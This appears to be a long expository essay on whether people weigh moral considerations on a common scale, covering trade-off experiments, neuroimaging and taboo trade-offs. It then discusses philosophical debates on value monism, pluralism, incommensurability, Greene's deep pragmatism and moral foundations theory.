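The estimated weight on civilians was 0.61 when both groups were unwilling. For the option (1, 4), rightness is then √0.61 + √(0.39 × 4), or 0.78 + 1.25, which makes 2.03. When the soldiers had volunteered, the weight on civilians rose to 0.80. Here are the results for all four options:

| Civilians spared, soldiers saved (millions) | *α* = 0.61 | *α* = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
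| (3, 0) | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| (2, 2) | 1.99 | **1.90** |
| (1, 4) | **2.03** | 1.79 |
| (0, 6) | 1.53 | 1.10 |

The function gives a higher value to (1, 4) in the first case and to (2, 2) in the second. Compromises score higher because of the square roots. The first million civilians add more to rightness than the third million, so it is worth sacrificing some people in a group that is doing well to help a group that is doing badly.

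When the civilians had supported the war, the estimated weight was 0.49, so the two groups counted about equally. With only these four options, (1, 4) would still rank highest under the function. If the country could choose any point in between, it would save about 3.4 million soldiers at a weight of 0.61 and 4.1 million at 0.49.

This function describes the average answer and may not describe any individual's. If 56% of people always saved all 6 million soldiers and the rest saved none, the average would also be about 3.4 million, even though nobody had compromised. The evidence that people strike a balance comes from the individual answers.

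### Greene's reply and what consistency can show

Greene's (2023) main point in reply, stated in the title of his letter, was that his theory "does not deny" that people can compromise. According to Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) in *Reply to Greene*, he said that his model can respond to incentives and cited research with Amitai Shenhav on how the brain integrates emotional and utilitarian considerations.

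The researchers replied that he had missed their central claim, that people make compromises that respect the axiom. Responding to incentives is not enough to satisfy it, since the simulated participants who did respond to incentives still violated it a median of 45 times. They also argued that Greene and Shenhav's research measured only how acceptable people found extreme actions, so a model based on it could not predict how many civilians someone would sacrifice or explain why that person's answers should be consistent.

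Guzmán and his co-authors clearly have the stronger argument about absolute demands. If people treated the ban on killing civilians as absolute, they would not have made so many compromises, or made them so consistently. But some people may still treat it that way. In both framings, 367 participants, about a fifth of the total, gave the same extreme answer every time. An absolute demand explains their answers as well as very lopsided weights do.

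The case for an unconscious optimizer is weaker. Guzmán and colleagues argue that conscious reasoning could not produce consistent compromises, because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between solutions. But a simple rule can keep choices consistent without any memory of earlier ones. Suppose someone always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers. When the options lie on a straight line, *c* × *s* is greatest at that point, so this person chooses exactly as if maximizing a rightness function. The participants' average answers did not follow this rule, since participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But some participants may have used a rule of this kind, perhaps adjusting it when each civilian death saved very many or very few soldiers.

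Many economists say only that people choose *as if* they were maximizing something, and take no position on what happens in the mind. Guzmán and colleagues go further and claim that rightness functions exist in memory. The experiment supports the first claim much better than the second.

Both claims are compatible with there being several moral concerns. Guzmán and his co-authors are themselves pluralists about psychology. They think that separate evolved systems deal with kin, trading partners and allies, and that people need the trade-off system, with its common scale, for cases where these systems conflict.

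Greene has since revised his view. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he accepts that such dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He maintains, mainly from studies of people with brain damage, that emotional and rational responses come from distinct processes. His view is compatible with weighing, since each process could supply a consideration that the mind then puts on a common scale.

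### A general-purpose scale

If people do weigh moral considerations, they may use the same mental processes they use for everyday choices, such as which sandwich to eat. Shenhav and Greene looked for evidence of this in the brain in *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms to Integrate Representations* (2010). According to Harvard Gazette's *What's right for me?* (2010), 34 people in a scanner considered whether to save one life for certain or try to save several with no guarantee of success. If the attempt could save ten people and had a 40% chance of working, its "expected moral value" would be 10 × 0.4, or four lives.

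Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, varied with this expected value. Activity in other regions varied with the number of lives alone or the probability alone. Because the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is also active when people choose food or decide how to spend money, Shenhav and Greene concluded that at least some moral decisions use general mechanisms for valuing things.

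In 2014 they studied dilemmas that provoke stronger emotions. In an example from Science News' *Scans suggest how the mind solves ethical dilemmas*, a grenade lands in a café with ten people inside, and someone can throw it onto the patio, where it will kill a lone diner. The left amygdala was more active when people found an action more emotionally repellent. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex seemed to become involved when they judged the dilemma as a whole. Greene cited this research in his letter. It fits poorly with his earlier idea that the mind treats the emotional alarm as an absolute demand, because other considerations can outweigh a demand that goes into an overall assessment.

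Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, found less overlap between morality and money. They scanned 25 students in Zurich during two tasks with the same structure. In one, they chose between 20 francs immediately and a larger sum later. In the other, they decided whether to end a coma patient's life support so that the patient's organs could save up to ten other people. The patient's criminal record ranged from none to serial murder.

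Formulas of the same type fitted both sets of choices very well. But the value of the money was related to activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, while the value of not harming the patient was related to activity in other regions, including the right temporoparietal junction. The researchers concluded that people value lives and money in at least partly distinct "neural currencies". They also found no relation between how strongly the students discounted delayed money and how strongly the patient's record affected their moral choices.

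The two results conflict less than they seem to. Activity related to the number of people the organs could save was not specific to the moral task, which fits Shenhav and Greene's finding. Ugazio and colleagues also allow that the brain may combine moral and financial values when a decision requires it, and their experiment never required anyone to trade a life for money. Only the moral task involved thinking about other people, which could explain the activity in the temporoparietal junction. With 25 participants, the failure to find a shared region is weak evidence that none exists.

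Both experiments are also limited as evidence in the dispute about foundations because their moral tasks were about saving and ending lives. We can infer little about how someone would weigh a life against a betrayal from how they multiply lives by probabilities, or from the pattern of brain activity that predicts how wrong an act seems.

Behaviour offers a more direct test of a general scale. Cohen and colleagues asked American students to value people and objects, including a nun, five terrorists and a toaster, relative to a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* uses these numbers to predict other people's choices. In the first experiment, British students read that one person was about to die and decided whether to save that person by sacrificing another. A model based on the American students' valuations accounted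 for 88% of the variation in how often the British students saved the person with the higher value and how long they took to decide. They chose faster and more predictably when the two values were further apart.

The model did even better with Chinese students, at 93%, but only after the researchers allowed for a strong bias towards doing nothing. Without this adjustment, the figure was 32%. These percentages describe averages over many similar choices, which are much easier to predict than single choices. Still, ratings from one group predicted the choices of another group on a different continent, an impressive result that a common scale explains well. The ratings probably reflect more than one moral concern, since people who value a nun above a terrorist may be considering what each deserves as well as the harm of dying.

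### Taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-offs" for exchanges that set a sacred value, such as a life, against an ordinary one, such as money. Even thinking about these exchanges makes people angry. Ugazio and colleagues mention the outrage that follows when people learn that a company has put a price on lives in deciding whether to recall a dangerous car.

In experiments that Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or spend the million dollars on the hospital's other needs. Participants were outraged if he chose the other needs. They also thought worse of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so immediately. In another version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver. Tetlock calls this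 a tragic trade-off because both options involve a sacred value. Participants thought better of the administrator if he took his time over this decision.

Tetlock and Fiske used Fiske's four relational models in 1997 to suggest that people are upset because someone has applied market pricing to something that belongs to another kind of relationship. A parent who works out a fair price for their child has misunderstood what a parent is, even if the price is very high and the parent refuses to sell.

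People do not always put life ahead of money, although these reactions suggest that they do. They buy cars without every available safety feature and vote against taxes that would pay for more ambulances. They may well have an exchange rate between the two that they would be ashamed to state. Tetlock also argued that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a tragic one, for instance by pointing out that the hospital's million dollars would save other patients. A declared refusal to trade is therefore weak evidence that someone cannot weigh the values involved, a point Gray and Schein made about opponents of genetically modified food.

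A study of political conflict is harder to explain by either weighing or fixed priority. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and their colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that required them to give up something many of them held sacred. Among those who held it sacred, adding money to the deal increased violent opposition, while a symbolic concession from the other side reduced it. On a simple common scale, money should make a deal slightly better, and under fixed priority it should make no difference. The offer of money probably made a painful compromise seem like a bribe. One could still fit this to a common scale by giving the insult a negative weight, but if researchers may add a new factor whenever a prediction fails, no result could show that people don't use a common scale.

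Tetlock's distinction may also explain why participants in the war experiment compromised so readily. They exchanged lives for lives, which is a tragic trade-off. Guzmán and colleagues might have found many more people at the extremes if the alternative to killing civilians had been a more expensive war.

### Trades between foundations

The war experiment has a similar limitation for moral foundations theory. Every trade was between lives, so a monist could say that participants were only weighing harm against harm. The framings may have introduced fairness, since participants gave less weight to people who had chosen to take part, but this only changed the rate at which they exchanged lives. They never had to trade one foundation for another, such as loyalty for purity.

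*Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* lists other studies of conflicts between foundations, including loyalty against fairness (as in Waytz's study of whistleblowing), purity against care, and authority against fairness. It notes that most of these studies did not ask people to choose one foundation over another. Researchers usually subtracted one questionnaire score from another. If someone scores 4 on care and 3 on purity, the difference of 1 does not measure how much degradation that person would accept to prevent a given amount of suffering.

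Some researchers have used money instead. Graham, Haidt and Nosek, for example, asked people how much they would want to be paid to kick a dog. In principle, this puts all the foundations on one scale. Someone who wants $1,000 to insult a parent and $100,000 to kick the dog apparently thinks the kick is worse. But people could also refuse to do something for any amount of money, and the method cannot rank two acts that the same person refuses. It also turns every question into a taboo trade-off, so the answers partly measure how people feel about being paid to do wrong.

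The article on moral trade-offs finds that they help to predict political attitudes. This makes them useful for studying differences between people, but a test for a common scale must check whether one person's choices are consistent with one another. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a method that could do part of this, although its subjects were AI systems. The models chose between violations of seven principles adapted from moral foundations theory, and the researchers tested whether the choices were transitive. For example, a model that ranked loyalty above fairness and fairness above purity should also rank loyalty above purity. Not every model's choices had this structure.

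If human participants ranked their options transitively, that would be some evidence that they weigh values on one scale, but people with fixed priorities would also rank them transitively. To detect weighing, researchers would have to vary the amounts at stake. Suppose a woman thinks that letting down three teammates is as bad as cheating ten strangers out of their places in a queue, and that cheating the strangers is as bad as digging up a grave. On a common scale, letting down three teammates must then be as bad as digging up the grave. If she would rather let down eight teammates than dig up the grave, no single scale fits all her answers.

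One such mismatch could be a mistake. But if mismatches were common, and much more common between foundations than within one, they would be good evidence that people have no common scale for loyalty, fairness and purity. Guzmán's theory, in which the mind builds a new rightness function for each situation, could still be true. A person could then weigh loyalty against fairness consistently in one situation, and fairness against purity consistently in another, without using a common scale across the two.

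## Philosophical arguments: whether plural concerns mean plural values

People's moral psychology, including how they settle conflicts between loyalty, fairness and purity, does not determine how many ultimate values there are. A utilitarian might accept that people are born with all five foundations and still hold that only happiness ultimately matters, so that loyalty is good only when it makes people happier. Conversely, a philosopher who counts loyalty and fairness as separate values might agree with Kurt Gray that people notice a wrong only when they see a victim, and conclude that people therefore overlook some wrongs.

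Utilitarians may even want people to think like pluralists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a criterion of right action (what makes an act right) from a decision procedure (how people should decide what to do). Someone who calculated the total happiness at stake whenever a friend asked for help would be a poor friend and probably make fewer people happy than someone who just helped. So the number of values can't be inferred from how people decide, even when they decide well.

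Monists about value can call many things good. Even hedonists, who think pleasure is the only basic good, call lives, holidays and outcomes good. Tucker, in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, suggests asking them why each thing is good. They are monists if they always answer that it is a pleasure or contains some, whereas someone who sometimes answers "because it is beautiful" or "because it is knowledge" is a pluralist. Other pluralists go further and claim that there are several kinds of goodness, so that a friendship and a discovery are each good in their own way. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, calls this radical pluralism.

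### One standard or several duties

John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that morality needs a single ultimate standard, because if several principles had equal authority, nothing could decide between them when they conflicted. Someone who has to break a promise to save a life needs a reason for putting the life first, and Mill held that this reason is always the general happiness.

Henry Sidgwick made the case for a single standard in more detail in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He examined everyday rules about promises, truthfulness and gratitude, and found that they seem clear only until someone asks about exceptions, such as whether a promise still binds if the other person obtained it by fraud or if keeping it would now hurt them. Sidgwick thought that people settle such questions by tacitly considering the general happiness. But he also found it reasonable for people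 to put their own happiness first, and could not show that this always agrees with promoting everyone's, so he was left with two standards. Heathwood quotes his fear that the "Cosmos of Duty" would collapse into "a Chaos".

The argument also has a gap, because even if people need a way to settle every conflict, that is no evidence that one exists. A judge, for example, has to decide every case, even when the law gives no answer.

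W. D. Ross rejected the demand for a single standard in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several "prima facie" duties, which bind a person unless a stronger duty outweighs them. They include keeping promises, making amends, showing gratitude, being just, helping others and not harming them. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for something trivial should break the promise to help accident victims, but still has to make it up to the friend. Ross thought no formula ranks these duties and people have to judge each case.

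Ross supported this view with an example. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, doing something else for another person would produce 1,001, and all other effects are equal. A utilitarian has to say that one should break the promise, which Ross thought plainly wrong. Utilitarians usually reply that broken promises damage trust, but Ross had already ruled out such effects. Stratton-Lake, in *Recalcitrant Pluralism*, adds that prima facie duties connect why an act is right with why a good person does it and why others may resent its omission. For example, a friend left waiting would resent the broken promise even if it did not reduce overall happiness.

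Ross was also a pluralist about what is good. As Heathwood recounts, he asked readers to compare two universes with equal pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones, and then two universes with equal virtue, one full of pleasure and the other full of pain. If the virtuous universe is better in the first pair and the pleasant one is better in the second, virtue and pleasure are both good in themselves. Monists can answer that virtue so reliably leads to pleasure that people mistake it for something good in itself. But pluralists could use the same kind of argument against pleasure, so monists need a reason to distrust only the intuitions that count against them.

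Monists also ask pluralists to explain why their lists contain the goods they do, a complaint that resembles Suhler and Churchland's about the list of moral foundations. If the basic goods are knowledge, pleasure and friendship, any feature that explained why all three belong on the list would seem to be the one thing that makes them good. Heathwood points out that pluralists can ask monists why their list contains only pleasure, and monists may have no better answer.

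Isaiah Berlin, a pluralist, thought that ideals such as liberty and equality, or justice and mercy, conflict so deeply that no society can fully achieve them all, and that some of these conflicts have no rational solution. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, illustrates the conflict between knowledge and happiness with a person who learns that their spouse has been unfaithful. But conflict alone does not show that there are several values, because even a hedonist, who values only pleasure, has to give something up when they can attend only one of two concerts.

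Graham and colleagues open their account of moral foundations theory with a passage from Berlin. He says that the number of values a person can pursue while remaining recognizably human is finite, and that this is why people can understand ideals they do not share. Moral foundations could help explain this understanding, but a person can understand why a duellist dies for honour without thinking that honour is worth dying for.

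### Regret over the right choice

Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams based an argument for pluralism on regret. It runs roughly like this:

1. People can reasonably regret a lesser good that they gave up for a greater one.
2. This is reasonable only if the lesser good had something that the greater good lacks.
3. If both were amounts of the same value, the greater good would lack nothing.
4. So some goods differ in the kind of value they have.

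Stocker imagines someone choosing between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy. Even if the beach is the better choice, the person might reasonably regret the lost insight. Heathwood contrasts this with a choice between a medium and a large chocolate milkshake. If the large one is better, it would be silly to regret missing the medium one, because the large one contains everything the medium one offered.

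Thomas Hurka, himself a pluralist, thinks the third step is wrong. Suppose someone can give ten units of pleasure to one person or five to another, and rightly chooses the ten. They can still regret that the other person gets nothing, even if pleasure is the only value. In *Author Replies to Critics*, Hurka (1996) also gives cases where the pleasures come at different times and cases where they feel different, such as the pleasures of eating bagels and discussing philosophy. In all three kinds of case, the greater pleasure does not contain the lesser one as a part. Hurka thinks people should be glad about the good they chose and also regret the other, in proportion to how good it would have been.

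The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is not *moral* regret. For a hedonist, pleasure matters morally but it makes no difference who has it, so choosing the ten units involves no moral loss. The objection is fair if regret has to be about losing a kind of value. But people usually regret losing particular things, such as a friend's pleasure or an afternoon's conversation, and a monist can say that these were good.

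Stocker replied in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service that regret is reasonable in Hurka's example only because the example already involves plural values. According to Hurka, Stocker treats one person's pleasure and another's as different kinds of good. This preserves the regret argument for plural values, but it implies at least as many values as there are people, which is a different pluralism from that of care, loyalty and purity.

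Other monists suggest that people reasonably regret having to choose at all, and confuse this with regretting the option they gave up. Heathwood replies that one cannot have both milkshakes either, so the same confusion should make it seem reasonable to regret the medium one, and it does not. Hurka's answer is better because it explains why the milkshake case differs from cases involving people.

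A witness who tells the police about a friend's theft may feel bad about it afterwards. Psychologists can find out how common this feeling is, but an argument for plural values must also show that the feeling is appropriate and that only plural values could make it so. A monist could say that the witness was right to prevent a greater harm to shopkeepers and still regrets the harm to the friend. On Beal's view, the conflict may come from seeing the thief in two ways.

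### Having no common unit

Critics often say that pluralism makes rational choice impossible because different values are incommensurable. Chang argues that this confuses incommensurability with incomparability. Values are incommensurable if they have no common unit. Two things are incomparable with respect to some consideration, such as beauty or well-being, if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive relation of value holds between them.

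The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. If the side of a square is 1, its diagonal is √2, and the Pythagoreans discovered that no unit fits a whole number of times into both. The diagonal is still longer than the side, so lengths can be compared even without a common unit. Values might similarly have an order of importance without any fact about *how much* more important one is than another.

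Philosophers use an argument from small improvements to show that one thing can be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, following Chang, calls it the small improvement argument. In Joseph Raz's example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist.

1. Neither career is better than the other.
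2. The legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the original two careers were not equally good.

If both careers were worth exactly 100, for example, and the pay rise made the legal career worth 101, the legal career would be better than the musical one. It does not seem to be better, so the two cannot have been equal.

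The same test works for moral choices. Suppose the witness thinks that reporting the friend is neither better nor worse than keeping quiet. She then learns that the shopkeeper will give 20 dollars to charity if someone identifies the thief, which makes reporting slightly better than it was. If the two options had been exactly balanced, the donation should make reporting the better choice, but she may well still feel torn.

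One reply is that she does not know enough. With more information, she might see that one option was better all along. Another is that "better" is vague, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and for some pairs of options it may be indeterminate which is better.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts the argument but denies that such options are incomparable. She thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they do not seem exactly equal. Chang imagines a line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. She argues that a small difference in creativity cannot make one sculptor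 comparable with Mozart and the next incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. Some critics distrust this argument because it resembles the reasoning that one more grain cannot turn a few grains of sand into a heap.

Whichever reply is right, pluralism does not make all values incomparable. As Heathwood says, understanding Einstein's theory of relativity is surely better than one lick of a lollipop, even if understanding and pleasure are separate values. Betraying a friend to a murderer is worse than taking an extra biscuit, whether or not loyalty and fairness can be measured in a common unit.

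Monism does not guarantee exact comparisons either. The philosopher Franz Brentano thought it absurd to say that the pleasure of a good cigar, multiplied by 127, would equal the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony. If he was right, even two pleasures may lack a common unit. The consistent choices in Guzmán's war experiment are therefore evidence that people can compare lives, but they don't show how many values those comparisons involve.

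Even if some options are incomparable, a choice between them may be justified. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that people need only choose an option that is not worse than any other. But a series of such choices can leave someone worse off. A clarinettist could switch to a legal career, since neither career is better, and then, for the same reason, to a musical career slightly worse than her first. She might then pay to get her original career back, and end up where she started with less money. John Broome thinks she can avoid being irrational by treating her first choice as settled unless she is prepared to disown it. So people can choose sensibly without a common unit of value, but they may have to take their earlier choices into account.

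### Which values are fundamental

Many pluralists think that fundamental values have no common standard, but Chang and other moderate pluralists think the standard is a "covering value", a more comprehensive value that includes the ones in conflict. In Chang's example, a philosophy department has to choose between a very original candidate who knows little about the history of philosophy and an unoriginal one who knows slightly more. The covering value is philosophical talent, which consists partly of originality and partly of historical knowledge. The department should choose the original candidate, who has more of this talent.

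For this to be pluralism, originality and historical knowledge must be more fundamental than talent. Philosophers call this relation grounding. One thing grounds another if the second exists because of the first. The candidate has talent because she is original, and it would be odd to say that she is original because she has talent. A monist about value reverses the order, saying for instance that loyalty is good because it contributes to happiness.

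Moderate pluralists still have to explain what determines the weight of each value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a martini is a certain proportion of gin and vermouth by stipulation, but nobody can stipulate how much originality counts. Comparing talent with kindness would also require a further covering value. If these covering values lead up to a single value that covers everything, moderate pluralists must show that it also depends on the many values below it.

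Moderate monists keep one fundamental value but allow it to vary in quality as well as quantity. Mill, for example, held that intellectual pleasures are worth more than bodily ones. This helps explain regret, because someone who gives up a conversation for an ice cream misses a distinct quality of pleasure. But moderate monists have to explain why intellectual pleasures are worth more. If being intellectual adds value, that looks like a second source of value besides pleasure. They also have to say how five units of intellectual pleasure compare with a million units of pleasure from ice cream.

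A moderate monist and a moderate pluralist could agree about every choice and disagree only about which values explain the others. If so, no record of people's choices could settle their dispute.

### Greene's common currency

In a 2013 Carnegie Council talk about his book *Moral Tribes*, Joshua Greene began with the problem of getting individuals to cooperate. In his example, four people each get 10 dollars and can put the money into a shared pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes, each leaves with 20 dollars. If one person keeps the 10 dollars, that person leaves with 25 and the others with 15. Greene thinks morality evolved to solve this problem within groups, mostly through emotions such as guilt, gratitude and contempt.

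Groups that have solved the problem of cooperation in different ways can come into conflict. Greene imagines tribes of herders, some with private land and others with a common herd, who move onto the same new pasture. He also describes an experiment by Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues in which people in different cities repeatedly played a game where they could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish one another. Cooperation began high and stayed high in Boston and Copenhagen. It stayed low in Athens and Muscat, where some people who contributed little punished those who had contributed.

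*Metamorality without Moral Truth* (Kraaijeveld and Sauer, 2018) reconstructs the rest of Greene's argument. Greene thinks that gut reactions are a poor guide to problems for which neither evolution nor experience has prepared people, so conflicts between tribes call for deliberate reasoning. He also thinks that, since nobody has reliable access to moral truth, people should look for values they already share. In his view, everyone cares about happiness and can understand the idea of counting each person's equally. He therefore proposes that groups settle their disputes by trying to maximize happiness impartially. He calls this form of utilitarianism "deep pragmatism" and describes happiness as its "common currency".

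The argument needs at least two further premises. People may all value happiness but also value other things, such as their god's approval or their country's honour, so Greene has to explain why only the shared value should count in settling their disputes. People also mostly care more about their own and their family's happiness than about strangers', so they do not already value happiness impartially. Thomas Nagel pointed out that impartiality does not lead only to utilitarianism. Immanuel Kant's and John Rawls's theories are also impartial, and both protect individuals from being sacrificed for greater total happiness.

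Kraaijeveld and Sauer consider five objections and find one serious. Greene looks for a common currency because he thinks people cannot rely on moral truth, yet he dismisses intuitions against utilitarianism, such as the refusal to push a man off a footbridge, as unreliable. If there is no moral truth for an intuition to get wrong, it is hard to see what makes it unreliable. Greene could say that these intuitions lead to conflict or unhappiness, but he would then be assuming that those are what to avoid.

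Even if every group accepted Greene's proposal to use happiness as a common currency, that would not make happiness the only value. People could use the currency to settle disputes, as they use money, while continuing to value different things.

### Reducing the foundations to welfare

Sam Harris makes the stronger claim that happiness, or more broadly well-being, is all that matters. In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), he asks readers to imagine a universe in which every conscious creature suffers as much as possible for as long as possible. He argues that if anything is bad, this is, and that any move away from it is an improvement. He compares the possible ways of living to a landscape whose height represents well-being. The landscape may have several equally high peaks, so very different societies could be equally good.

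Nearly every pluralist can agree about that universe, because nearly all of them count suffering as bad. The example shows that well-being matters a great deal, but not that nothing else does. Ross's comparison of two universes with equal pleasure but unequal virtue is a better test, because it holds one possible value constant and changes another.

If Harris is right that people condemn desecration because they expect it to cause harm, they may be wrong that it does. To conclude that desecration is bad only when it reduces well-being, one has to assume that people are right to object to it only for that reason. Someone could also mistakenly think that loyalty matters in itself, and a survey of their opinions would not reveal the mistake.

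Well-being may itself have several parts. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people a lifetime of convincing, pleasant illusions. Many feel that such a life would be worse than an ordinary one, which suggests that pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life go well. Heathwood notes that some monists can explain this, since people on the machine do not get much of what they want. But if well-being includes pleasure, knowledge and friendship as separate goods, Harris's reduction of the five foundations to well-being would still leave several values.

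### Describing morality and endorsing it

Jost's objection that calling jingoism, obedience and prejudice "moral" makes them respectable depends on two meanings of the word. A historian might call the Inquisition's convictions moral, meaning that inquisitors saw heresy as a grave wrong. People who call a neighbour moral are praising her. Haidt's team uses the word in the historian's sense, so calling purity a moral foundation does not imply that anyone should obey it.

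Jost's worry is still reasonable if readers tend to hear the word "moral" as praise. Researchers could test this by describing the same attitudes as "moral concerns" to some people and as "group attitudes" to others, then asking how acceptable the attitudes seem. Even a large effect would only be a reason to use the word carefully. To show that loyalty, authority and purity have no value, Jost would need a standard for judging them. Evidence that people who score high on them are more prejudiced would not be enough, because a concern can have value and still lead people to do harm. For example, parents' care for their own children can make them unfair to other people's children.

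Haidt sometimes argues for moral views as well as describing them. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), he says he doesn't know which moral theory is best for people's private lives, but he sees no convincing alternative to utilitarianism for laws and public policy in diverse Western democracies. His version draws on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who stressed people's need for strong bonds and shared rules. Haidt thinks policymakers should aim for the greatest total good, while remembering that people rarely flourish without such bonds. He also argues that conservatives are often better than liberals at protecting the norms and institutions that hold a community together.

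The best-known pluralist about moral psychology is therefore close to being a monist about the aims of public policy. These positions are consistent, because if loyalty and respect for authority help people to flourish, a utilitarian has reason to protect them without valuing them in themselves. But his theory of moral foundations does not establish that policy should aim at the greatest total good, so someone could accept all of his psychology and still prefer a policy that puts rights or equality first.

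This position also changes what Haidt and Jost disagree about. If the binding foundations matter for policy because of their effects, evidence that they increase prejudice counts directly against them, while evidence that they increase trust and mutual help counts for them. Saying that Haidt is only describing morality does not answer Jost's criticism of this part of his view.

### Whether moral judgments have anything in common

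In articles published in 2012 and 2014, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley argued that moral judgments have no unifying feature, contrary to what monists and many pluralists assume. They looked for one in what the judgments are about, how they feel, what they are for and what happens in the brain. In each case, they concluded that the proposed feature was missing from some moral judgments or also present in nonmoral ones. Both worked on the 2011 brain-scanning study in which harm, dishonesty and sexual disgust activated largely different networks.

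If they are right, "moral judgment" may be a category like "weed". Gardeners use the word sensibly, but botanists have no theory of weeds, because the plants have little in common except that gardeners don't want them. This would be a bigger problem for monists about psychology, who propose that all moral judgments share one basis. But it would also be a problem for pluralists who want to list the foundations of *morality*, since they need some way to decide which concerns belong on the list. Graham and colleagues' five criteria would help them choose useful categories but would not identify a natural boundary between moral concerns and others.

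The failure to find a feature common to all moral judgments is good evidence that none exists only if the search was thorough. Curry and others would say that moral judgments share the function of supporting cooperation. To answer them, Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley have to point to moral judgments that do not serve this function, such as the condemnation of private acts that affect nobody else. Cooperation theorists can reply that such judgments once helped to hold groups together, which is hard to check.

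A lack of unity among moral judgments also does not show that there are several values. A doctor may use a thermometer, a blood test and an X-ray to look for a single infection. Similarly, a monist about value could regard care, loyalty and disgust as different, imperfect ways of noticing threats to well-being. Conversely, people could use one mental process to judge acts that are wrong for different reasons, just as they use their eyes to recognize both gold and rain.

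Psychology can have more influence when it suggests that an intuition is unreliable. If people condemn certain foods or sexual acts because disgust evolved to protect them from disease, that may be a reason to trust the condemnation less. But evolution also plausibly explains why people care about children and dislike cheats. Anyone who uses evolution to dismiss purity but not care has to explain why an evolutionary origin discredits only one of them. One possible reason is that disgust responds to signs of disease even when there is no disease, while compassion usually responds to real suffering. That reason, however, already assumes that suffering matters and that impurity does not matter in itself.
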